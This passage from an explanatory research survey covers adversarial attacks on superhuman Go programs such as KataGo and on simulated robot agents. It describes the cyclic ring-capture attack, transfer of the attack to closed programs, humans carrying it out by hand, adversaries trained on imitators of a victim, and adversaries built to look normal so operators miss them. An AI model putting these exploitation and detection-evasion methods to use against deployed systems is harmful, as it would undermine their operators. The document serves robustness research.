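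The patch also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whichever player moves first loses its stones, so both players should leave the area alone. The patch sometimes forces the program to move there anyway. In one example, Black could win by 8.5 points by passing, but the patch makes it play into the standoff and lose by 25.5. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained an adversary starting from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random weights. That adversary repeatedly set up standoffs and beat the patched program, but it lost to the original.

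### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program from a random start, they got an adversary that wins by capturing stones. It places a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties. KataGo usually has plenty of time to escape or to capture some of the surrounding stones, but does not respond to the danger until too late. Captured stones are lost under any scoring rule, so Lan and colleagues' objection doesn't apply.

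In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary plays White against the patched KataGo, which uses 1,600 visits per move:

- **Moves 1–9.** The adversary plays poor opening moves. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is already above 90%.
- **Move 20.** The adversary starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges, and KataGo takes the centre.
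- **Move 74.** The adversary begins to use the "dead" stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left. This takes more than 100 moves, during which KataGo's group there closes into a ring.
- **Move 189.** Until this move, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple reply and won by a huge margin. Afterwards it cannot.
- **The end.** The game lasts another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way to recover.

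Wang and colleagues' Go expert thinks that someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the following matches:

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
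| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary trained only against patched networks but did at least as well against the original, so its wins do not depend on the patch. The last two figures are much less precise than the others because each comes from only 50 games. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 69 to 91% and 58 to 84%, so they do not establish that ten million visits protect KataGo better than one million. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang and colleagues give the win rate at ten million visits as 76.7%. KataGo also ran 1,024 parallel search threads at ten million visits, compared with 10 at one million, and more threads tend to make a search of the same size slightly weaker.

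The games are rarely close. The selection published on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes ten games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes.

Training the adversary took about 2,220 V100 days, or 14% of the estimate for KataGo. That estimate is meant as a lower bound, so the true share may be smaller. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the 57 million that KataGo had played against itself. Its share of computation was higher than its share of games mostly because the victim searched deeply at the end of the curriculum, which made each game take more computation. The attack would also have worked with less training, since a version trained with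 7.6% of KataGo's computation already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The cyclic adversary loses to human novices. Other strong Go programs are also vulnerable to the cyclic attack, and people have learned to carry it out by hand. All the results in the table predate the KataGo networks that its developer retrained on cyclic positions.

### What search protects against

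More search lowers the adversary's win rate, but this could happen even if KataGo judges the rings no better. With more search, KataGo may form fewer rings. Its moves also differ more from those the adversary's sampling variant predicts, which could make the adversary miss chances to exploit it.

To distinguish between these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Their expert found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and they reran its search there with more visits. KataGo ranked a correct move first in two positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. The rings were already on the board, so the improvement must come from better judgment, although ten hand-picked positions are a small sample.

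An adversary can respond by setting deeper traps. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating the newest network without search, using a different trick that left KataGo's large groups short of liberties, but it won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps it mostly used the cyclic attack, though it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. The expert attributes this to early traps that closed too quickly. If KataGo's fatal mistake comes only one or two moves before the capture, even a moderate search can find the capture and avoid it.

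The traps grew longer during training. In 25 wins by an older adversary against a victim with little search, the decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured. In 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

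Looking even a few moves further ahead can be too much for such a large search, because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. If 10 replies are worth considering at every move, there are a million sequences of 6 moves and 100 million of 8. KataGo's policy is meant to narrow the search to the few that matter, but it steers the search away from a saving move if it gives that move a low probability. The value network cannot correct this if it also evaluates the ring as safe. The search therefore has to reach the capture often enough to change the averages.

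Some of KataGo's wins with more search are also due to the adversary's mistakes. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine. The expert found that in five of these the adversary had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. Wang and colleagues reran those five positions with the recursive variant. Simulating 10 visits of the victim's search gave the correct move in two of them, 100 visits in three, and 100,000 visits in all five. A better model of the victim would probably raise the win rate against deep search, but each move would take more computation.

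Against the patched program at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and larger searches brought no improvement.

Search therefore stopped the pass attack almost completely, because the consequences appeared within two moves, but it protected much less against an attack that takes more moves to succeed. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, used about a hundredth as much search in its matches against professionals. Unlimited search would in theory remove every mistake, but it is impossible in practice.

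### A best response to an AlphaZero replica

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar attack to measure exploitability. Their method trains a network and a tree search to approximate the best response to a fixed opponent, and it queries the opponent's policy whenever it is the opponent's turn. It also works in games with hidden information. In poker, for example, the search uses the opponent's policy and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, given the opponent's bets so far.

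They first tested the method on opponents whose weaknesses other researchers had already calculated. Against simple poker players that always fold or always call, it won at least 97% of what a perfect best response would win. Against one that always raises, it reached only 89% in limit poker and 77% in a simplified form of no-limit poker. The 77% is probably too low, because it compares the method with an upper limit on the best possible result. Still, a method that doesn't fully exploit a player this simple could miss more of a strong player's weaknesses.

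In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the adversary won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move. If the players alternate colours, so that neither has an advantage on average, these win rates imply that the replica's exploitability is at least 0.8 without search and 0.3 with it, on a scale where 1 means that it loses every game. The corresponding figure for the original KataGo at 4,096 visits is about 0.95.

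This comparison doesn't show that KataGo is easier to exploit than AlphaZero, because the attacks differed. Both curricula increased the victim's search over time, but only Wang and colleagues also started with weaker versions of the victim. They also found the cyclic attack only after patching an easier weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker for 100,000 learning steps, an eighth of the 800,000 in AlphaZero's own training. Their experiment was still large, using about 130 of Google's specialised AI processors.

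It is also unclear whether the replica was superhuman at 800 visits. DeepMind has not released it, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of results against other programs. Depending on the starting point, they place it anywhere from the top 300 human players to slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to an earlier DeepMind program in 2016. Their attack on KataGo is stronger evidence that superhuman agents can be exploited, because there is no comparable doubt about KataGo's strength. The earlier result still shows that the approach was not limited to KataGo.

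### Changing the position instead of playing from it

Lan and colleagues asked whether Go programs make obvious mistakes in positions that differ only trivially from normal ones. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference. A stronger program, KataGo with 800 visits, served as the examiner. It had to confirm that each addition barely changed the outcome and that the victim's new move was a serious mistake:

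$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1, \qquad |Q(s', a') - V(s')| \ge 0.5$$

Here $s$ is the original position, $s'$ the altered one, and $a'$ the move the victim chooses in $s'$. $V$ is the examiner's estimate of the winning chances, and $Q$ is its estimate after $a'$. Further conditions ensured that the victim had played well in the original position and that its move there was still good in the altered one.

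Since the examiner could make the same mistake as the victim, Lan and colleagues had it explicitly evaluate the good move from the original position. They also ran the victim network first, because it needed less computation, and called the examiner only if the victim's answer had changed enough. This test removed more than 99% of the candidates.

They then varied KataGo's search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself. The table shows the share of games in which they found at least one altered position where KataGo chose a losing move.

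| Visits per move | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

These percentages make KataGo look more fragile than it is, because the attack on a game counts as a success if KataGo fails in just one of around 600,000 altered positions. A typical meaningless stone does not harm KataGo's play.

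Lan and colleagues also checked the examples with three amateur players, who quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90 of 100 examples. Given the original move as a hint, the amateurs could see that the new move was wrong in every example where the agent played without search, but in only 70% of those where it used search, because the remaining mistakes were too subtle for them.

Wang and colleagues object that KataGo's input also includes the sequence of moves, so an added stone makes it look as if KataGo has just chosen a strange move. Lan and colleagues' results partly support this. They found that the programs relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged KataGo's policy over two orderings of the recent moves, the attack's success rate without search fell from 84% to 58% for one stone and from 100% to 89% for two. The unusual history therefore explains some of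 the failures, but most remained after the averaging.

Wang and colleagues built an even stranger position by hand, in which Black can win by following a simple rule. If White threatens to separate two of Black's groups, Black connects them. Otherwise, Black connects any two other groups of its own. When KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the time, perhaps because missing a single reply in a long sequence loses the game.

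Positions like these can expose mistakes that never arise in an actual game. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not lead a program into the positions they had found, and they suggest training an opponent to do so. The cyclic adversary learned to steer KataGo into positions where it was weak, even when KataGo used far more search than the 50 visits in Lan and colleagues' main test.

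## Attacking an agent the adversary never trained against

Training an adversary usually takes a huge number of games against the victim, about a million for the cyclic attack on KataGo. An attacker may get only a few games against a program available only through an online interface. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could instead develop an attack on an open-source program and use it on the closed one, without seeing the closed program's weights, querying its network or playing it many times. If they are right, keeping a system closed does little to protect it from weaknesses it shares with public ones.

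### How well trained adversaries transfer

The main win rates from the robot games don't measure transfer, because Gleave and colleagues trained separate adversaries for each victim. More evidence comes from Go, partly because KataGo's older networks remain available.

The final cyclic adversary beat two KataGo networks that played without search: its main target, which was the strongest network at the time of the experiments, and one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It did poorly against a much earlier network, even though it had begun its own training against that network. Early versions of the adversary could beat the earliest network but not the later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks from different stages of KataGo's training have different vulnerabilities.

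Tseng and colleagues found that transfer between more recent networks depends heavily on the adversary. They trained a cyclic adversary against KataGo's May 2024 network and tested it on the December 2023 network, where it won 35% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. An adversary trained against the December network won only 27%, despite almost four times as much additional training. The transfer was between closely related networks, which have the same architecture and come from the same training run.

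Another of their adversaries won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits by luring it into giving away two stones that it could not win back. This adversary did much worse against older networks of the same design. KataGo's developer, David Wu, found that some older networks also misjudged the positions the adversary creates. They apparently had the same weakness, but the adversary had not learned how to lead them into those positions.

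As a harder test, Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies.

These rates are low enough to suggest that the problem is mostly KataGo's. A commenter on the web article *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* drew that conclusion, but withdrew it after Tony Wang, one of the Go paper's authors, replied. Wang's argument uses the Elo rating system, in which a player who wins a share $p$ of games against an opponent is weaker by

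$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

points. A 3.5% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 580 points. Someone that far below the top-rated human would still be among the best 250 players in the world, and ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human. Yet the adversary lost both of its games against Wang, a novice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's web page *Human games*. It had an inaccurate model of Wang too, but a player of real professional strength would not need an accurate one to beat a novice. The adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo must therefore come from a weakness in those programs, and the game records show that it won them with the cyclic attack.

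### A person carries out the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and another of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy himself. He had no computer assistance while playing. *Human games* reports these results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a bot based on KataGo | Normal game on the KGS Go server | Won 14 of 15 |
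| JBXKata005 | Bot receives nine handicap stones | Won the game shown |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won the game shown |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won the game shown |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, and its operators had no connection to the research team. In the one normal game Pelrine lost to it, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

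Handicap stones go on the board before the other player's first move. A professional who starts with nine would almost never lose to any person or program. Pelrine's win shows how much damage the attack can do, although one game is little evidence of how often he could repeat it.

The other samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for his win rate is about 68% to nearly 100% in normal games against the KGS bot, and about 30% to 93% against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Even the lower bound of 30% is far above the trained adversary's 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero.

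The attack still takes skill to carry out. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes Pelrine's level in Go as about that of an international master in chess, and says readers probably couldn't do the same.

Other people have reproduced the attack by hand. Wang and colleagues list successes against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, although the list gives no win rates. FineArt is the most relevant to security because it is closed-source, so its defeat shows that a strategy found on an open program can work against a closed one. It is made by the Chinese company Tencent. Tony Wang also pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them a nine-stone head start.

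A human expert has also beaten programs that should be harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues report that the expert reproduced their attacks by hand against KataGo networks trained on cyclic positions and against a program that uses a transformer instead of KataGo's type of network. These wins are less independent than the others because the expert was again Pelrine, who co-wrote that paper too.

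Some people dispute whether such wins count as a human beating the program. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found with a lot of computation. The article's author compared this to a chess player who prepares for a match with a computer and still gets credit for winning. The question matters for how we rank humans and programs, but not much for security, because once someone has run the search, anyone skilled enough can use the result.

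### Why the idea transfers better than the policy

The cyclic attack works only if the victim forms a ring and then fails to save it. Roughly,

$$P(\text{win}) \approx P(\text{ring forms}) \times P(\text{ring is captured} \mid \text{ring forms})$$

Suppose a program forms a ring in only 5% of games but fails to save it 90% of the time. The adversary would win just 4.5% of games, even though the program is almost as bad as KataGo at recognizing the danger.

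The evidence suggests the second factor is similar across programs. David Wu set up test positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program modelled on AlphaZero. He reported in the same discussion that all three badly misjudged ring-shaped groups, as KataGo did. Tony Wang cited a video in which FineArt and another closed program, Golaxy, made the same mistake. A program can misjudge a prepared position without reaching one like it in a game, so these tests don't show how easily an opponent could create one.

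The trained policy has trouble setting the trap. It learned which moves lead KataGo to build a ring, and another program may answer the same moves differently. The policy then has no other plan, because it learned only what worked against KataGo.

A person who understands the trap can adapt it to a new program. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives only the general steps of the attack, and the player can start the encirclement later from dead stones in the program's territory. None of these steps depends on exactly how a particular program replies, and a strong player can work out the rest with ordinary skill.

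Wu thought that differences in style between programs mattered less than the adversary's lack of practice against them. He expected an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to win consistently. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, but Tseng and colleagues did something similar with their transformer-based program. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it. A version trained further against it won 78%, even though the program searched 128 times as much in those games.

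Strong Go programs have shared weaknesses before. Tony Wang mentions two that were once common. One involved ladders, which are long zigzag chases that a player has to read to the end, and the other involved a complicated opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. Developers fixed both with targeted countermeasures. Programs that learn in similar ways seem to pick up similar faults, which helps an attacker who can practise on only one of them.

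It is less clear how far this extends beyond Go. The open programs above all follow AlphaZero's general design, and the closed ones probably do too. A person also has to be able to understand and carry out the adversary's strategy. That might be impossible for an attack that depends on a precise sequence of joint movements, like the robot goalkeeper's.

### Attacks that need few or no games against the victim

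If no similar system is available, an attacker might build a substitute from recordings of the victim. Casper (2021) explored this in his undergraduate thesis, *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that earlier adversarial policies would pose little threat in practice unless the attacker could easily play the victim many times and nobody was trying to detect the attack.

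The thesis uses the same simulated football game as the later white-box experiments. In one attack, the attacker trains an imitator of the victim using only demonstrations of the victim's play. The adversary then practises against the imitator without limit. After that, it either plays the real victim with no practice games against it, or trains against it a little first. Casper compared adversaries that had practised this way with others trained from scratch against the real victim.

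Another attack gives the adversary a model of the victim as extra input. For this, Casper developed an algorithm that learns from demonstrations both how the victim acts and how good the victim expects each action to be. The second part is an estimate of the victim's Q function,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

which adds the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$ to the discounted value of the state that follows. The adversary can use these predictions much as a white-box adversary uses the victim's real outputs. They are meant to help it learn more from each game, but it still trained against the real victim for 5 million steps, so this attack is far from query-free.

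Casper also tried to make adversaries harder to detect by requiring them to win while keeping their action probabilities close to those of a normal, well-trained player. A goalkeeper that plays almost normally is harder for an operator to notice than one that lies on the ground.

For comparison, Casper trained two adversaries with unlimited access to their victims, which won by averages of 11.9 and 10.8 points per game. He describes his findings as preliminary but sees potential for effective attacks. An adversary that practises against an imitator may also learn to exploit mistakes that only the imitator makes, because the imitator is most reliable in situations like those in the recordings, while an adversarial policy tries to create unusual ones.

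### Professional players and KataGo in 2026

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary games. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it in Seoul, with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points in each. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he resigned the first game on 17 July, won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July, and won the third by 11.5 points on 21 July.

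The conditions also limited KataGo's computation. It ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, and could not compute while Shin was thinking, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds per move.

Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin had chosen a two-stone handicap because he thought a human could not win an even game and that three stones would give him the advantage. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones. Even after the match, according to The Korea Times, he could not say with confidence that he would consistently win with that handicap.

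Nothing in the accounts of the games suggests that Shin used the cyclic attack. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. In the second game, he followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board, and later won a fight by cutting KataGo's central group in two (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). He won the third game mainly by securing territory.

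In Pelrine's games, an amateur gave a KataGo-based bot nine stones and won. KataGo's developer had begun training it on cyclic positions in late 2022, so this result may not carry over to the program that Shin faced.

In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who had lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid. His remarks were reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Ke described playing messy moves that the program follows until its position collapses, and said this could work even when the program receives nine stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the flaw.

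Ke said that researchers had first used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and that people then found they could do it too. This closely matches the history of the cyclic attack, so he was probably describing that work rather than a new discovery. The post includes no controlled test, win rates or game records. The claim is plausible for KataGo networks up to May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues could still beat with cyclic attacks. Checking it for current programs would require a series of games against a named network with a fixed amount of search, with both wins and losses published.

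## Why strong agents lose to weak opponents

Wang and colleagues let the public play against the cyclic adversary on the KGS Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it was ranked about 17 kyu, which is novice level, yet it wins almost every game against KataGo. The adversarial blocker in You Shall Not Pass never stands up. Neither adversary wins by playing well, so they must win because of how the victims respond to them.

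### Hiding the adversary from its victim

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner in You Shall Not Pass falls because of what it observes. They replaced the part of its input that describes the blocker's position with fixed values from a typical starting position. This "masked" runner acts as if the blocker had never moved. The runner's network and the blockers' policies stayed the same.

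| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

Seeing its opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker but makes it do far worse against the adversary, so the adversary is not winning by physical obstruction. Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear trend in the other games.

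An ideal decision-maker facing a fixed opponent would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. But the runner had no reason to learn to ignore its opponent's posture, which was useful throughout training. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the runner relies on features of the opponent that help in normal matches but are easy to manipulate. As evidence, they retrained a runner against a mix of the adversary and the normal blocker. It learned to withstand the adversary, but the normal blocker's win rate against it rose to 57%. This is weak support, because retraining can harm a policy in other ways. For example, a runner retrained against the adversary alone lost its ability to play against the normal blocker.

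The masking experiment shows that the runner falls because of what it sees, but not whether the adversary's posture has to be misleading in some specific way or merely unlike anything in training. Masking replaces that posture with a familiar one, which removes both possible causes at once.

### Opponents that are merely strange

Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliarity with one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of matches in You Shall Not Pass. The limp opponent is the more informative comparison because, like the adversary, it ends up on the ground. The runner can evidently get past a body on the floor, and falls only when that body moves in the ways the adversary learned.

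The evidence that strangeness is not enough comes mainly from one runner, because the results from the other games are harder to interpret. Both opponents also won less than 1% of Sumo matches, but a humanoid that doesn't balance falls over and loses before it has much chance to confuse its opponent. In Kick and Defend they won 30 to 50% of matches, but a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so we can't tell how many of the misses were due to the goalkeeper's strange behaviour.

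Go provides some similar evidence. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple attacks by hand, but none worked well against the version of KataGo that they had patched against the pass attack. They needed a learned strategy to beat that version, because odd moves alone were not enough.

### Activity inside the robot's network

Gleave and colleagues also looked for signs of unfamiliarity inside the victims' networks. At each time step, they recorded the outputs of two layers of 64 units, which gave a vector $h$ of 128 numbers. They collected 20,000 such vectors against each opponent. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, to the vectors from matches against one normal opponent:

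$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$, $\Sigma_k$ describes its shape, and $w_k$ is its share of the data. A low $p(h)$ means the network is in a state that rarely occurs in normal matches.

The victim's activations were least probable when it played the adversary, and only slightly more probable when it played the random opponent. Against other normal opponents, they were usually almost as probable as in new matches against the original opponent, but in Sumo Humans they were as improbable as against the random opponent.

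These results show that the adversary causes unusual activations in the victim's network, but not that these activations cause the defeat. The random blocker produced nearly the same effect on this measure but almost never won. The network also receives the positions of the victim's joints, so a runner that is already falling will have unusual activations whatever made it fall. Comparing only the steps before the runner loses its balance would help separate cause from effect.

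Gleave and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar data points near each other on a flat map. The adversary's points were separate from the normal opponent's and more scattered than the random opponent's. This is weaker evidence, because t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances or spread, and because they tried eight values of t-SNE's main setting and kept the one that gave the clearest picture.

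### How many numbers the adversary controls

Research on image classifiers had suggested that networks with more inputs are easier to attack. The reason is simplest to see in a model that multiplies each input by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If an attacker can shift each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible change in the output is

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

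With weights of similar size, this grows in proportion to $n$. Many small changes can add up to a large one.

Gleave and colleagues expected a victim to be more vulnerable when the adversary controls more dimensions of the victim's observation. The adversary controls the part that records its own joint positions, which is 15 numbers for an ant and 24 for a humanoid. As they predicted, the attack did much better in Sumo Humans than in Sumo Ants.

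The comparison is a weak test because the two games differ in much more than the number of inputs. An ant is harder to topple and has fewer motors to control, and its policy is a separately trained network. Also, in the simple model above, going from 15 inputs to 24 raises the attacker's maximum effect by only 60%. Real networks are not linear, so this calculation doesn't refute the hypothesis, but the ant's greater stability could explain the result just as well.

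A better experiment would use humanoids throughout and vary how many of the opponent's joints the victim observes, both in training and under attack. If victims that observed more joints lost more often, the number of inputs would be a much more convincing explanation.

In Go, an adversary can choose only from a limited set of legal moves each turn. Tseng and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for expecting Go to be easy to defend. The attacks succeeded anyway, so limiting the adversary's options each turn gives little protection over a game of several hundred moves.

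### Why self-play leaves weaknesses behind

The victim still had this weakness after long training against opponents trying to beat it, partly because self-play in practice differs from the idealised versions that provably reach an equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can fail. Suppose each new version of a player trains only against the one before it. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor, but none is harder to exploit than the first.

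One idealised method avoids the problem by training each version against the average of all earlier ones. The average then approaches an equal mix of the three moves, which no opponent can exploit. However, this guarantee applies to the average, and developers usually release a single late version. The guarantee also requires every new version to find an exact best response, but a neural network improves in small steps, using only the situations that arise in its games. As Gleave and colleagues note, it may never converge or may reach only a local equilibrium.

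In Go, self-play also rarely exposes a mistake that both players share. KataGo uses the same network for Black and White. If it wrongly evaluates a ring of its own stones as safe, it will probably evaluate an opponent's ring as safe too, so its search is unlikely to explore attacking the ring. Games that would correct the mistake are therefore rare. An adversary that starts from random weights does not share KataGo's judgment, and it is rewarded for beating KataGo.

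Such rings are also rare. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. KataGo's 57 million self-play games could still contain up to 57,000 of them, but they would vary in size, in the number of liberties, in whether they contained an eye, and in the condition of the groups inside and outside. Wu thinks what the network learns from ordinary races to capture a group does not carry over well enough to all these cases.

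Wu gives a similar explanation for the attack in which Tseng and colleagues' adversary lures KataGo into giving away two stones. That attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position and so prevents KataGo from taking back a stone it needs to. Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. The rule rarely matters, and similar shapes are usually harmless, so a network can do very well in self-play while ignoring it. In both attacks, KataGo seems to have learned something that nearly always works and missed a rare exception.

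Training can even remove accidental protection. Before the cyclic attack, the adversary used a trick that left large groups short of liberties. This trick worked better and better against the later KataGo networks without search, but its win rate against a much earlier network fell. Wang and colleagues' expert found no sign that the early network recognized the danger. When it was ahead, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group. A stronger player wastes fewer moves on groups it evaluates as safe, so it is more vulnerable when that evaluation is wrong.

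### Does Go become more transitive as players improve?

A game is transitive if its players can be ranked so that each one always beats those ranked below it. According to Wang and colleagues, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases. If so, self-play might cycle through strategies without improving early on, but it should work well once the players are strong, because a version that beats its predecessors will also beat most other opponents.

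Wang and colleagues see their results as evidence against this, because KataGo, one of the strongest Go players in the world, is part of a cycle in which it beats human amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to. The adversary is not highly skilled by any ordinary ranking, so its wins do not show that strong players beat one another in a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Strong programs and professionals might still form a fairly consistent ranking among themselves. But the results do show that a player near the top of such a ranking can lose to one near the bottom. KataGo's training games are between strong players, so they provide little evidence of how it will do against a weak player with an unusual strategy.

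David Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Rankings measure average performance, usually against opponents who are trying to play well.

### How KataGo misjudges a ring

When KataGo leaves a ring undefended, its value network fails to detect the danger. For most of a typical lost game, the network gives KataGo a winning probability of over 99%. This estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

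Wang and colleagues measured these errors with cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. An estimate of 50% has a loss of about 0.7 whoever wins. If KataGo gives itself a 99% chance of winning and is beaten, the loss is about 4.6. In games that KataGo lost, its cross-entropy loss was higher than in self-play for most of the game and approached the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. In one game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly for more than 20 moves during a ko fight, in which the players keep recapturing a single stone.

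To test whether the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, they broke the ring by swapping the colours of two adjacent stones, which left the score, the best next moves, the number of liberties and the safety of every group unchanged. In another, taken from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone, which altered the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards in each pair very differently. This is better evidence of a cause than the activation analysis of the robots, because almost nothing changed except the ring.

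They then compared KataGo's network activity on such pairs of positions. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26 of about 40, the values in two or three channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete. No earlier layer showed a comparable pattern. The difference was weaker when the ring was safe, and it disappeared in a control pair in which neither position had a complete ring.

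The same channels also differed when the original KataGo network and a later one trained on ring positions evaluated the same board. Networks given only more ordinary training differed much less from the original. This suggests that training on ring positions, and not just longer training, changed how the network processes rings.

The error probably starts before layer 26, since the original and retrained networks began to diverge gradually after layer 11 and differed sharply by layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem, but suggest intervening there. If changing those channels corrected KataGo's evaluation, it would show that they contribute to the mistake. So far, we know only that their activity depends on whether there is a ring.

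### Are convolutional networks to blame?

KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable in 2023 probably all used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer updates each point on the board mainly from its immediate neighbours, so information takes many layers to travel along a large group. KataGo also uses some board-wide summaries, but David Wu suspected that the network evaluates large groups mostly by this local process.

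His explanation is that such a network might count liberties by passing a running count from each stone to the next. In a chain that never meets itself, this method can count every liberty just once. In a ring, the count for the same liberty can arrive from both directions and continue round. The network might then count six or nine liberties for a ring that has three, and KataGo would leave the ring undefended. Small rings would cause no trouble, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and such rings occur constantly in training.

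This would explain KataGo's confidence and why breaking a ring changes its evaluation so much. But nobody has shown that the network counts this way. Gleave reported that networks whose layers covered larger neighbourhoods did no better, although this was not a clean test because the networks had learned from KataGo's old games instead of playing their own.

Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by building a Go program around a vision transformer, in which each layer can combine information from any two points on the board, however far apart. They otherwise trained it similarly to KataGo, using only games against itself. The strongest version had 16 layers and took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 processor to train.

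The program was strong enough for a useful test. The project's web page *Vision transformer* gives an estimated rating of 3,877 with 32,768 visits per move, comparable to the ratings of the best professionals. With 65,536 visits, it played three games against professionals, beating Yilun Yang by 12 points, losing to Ryan Li, and then beating Li by 4 points in a rematch.

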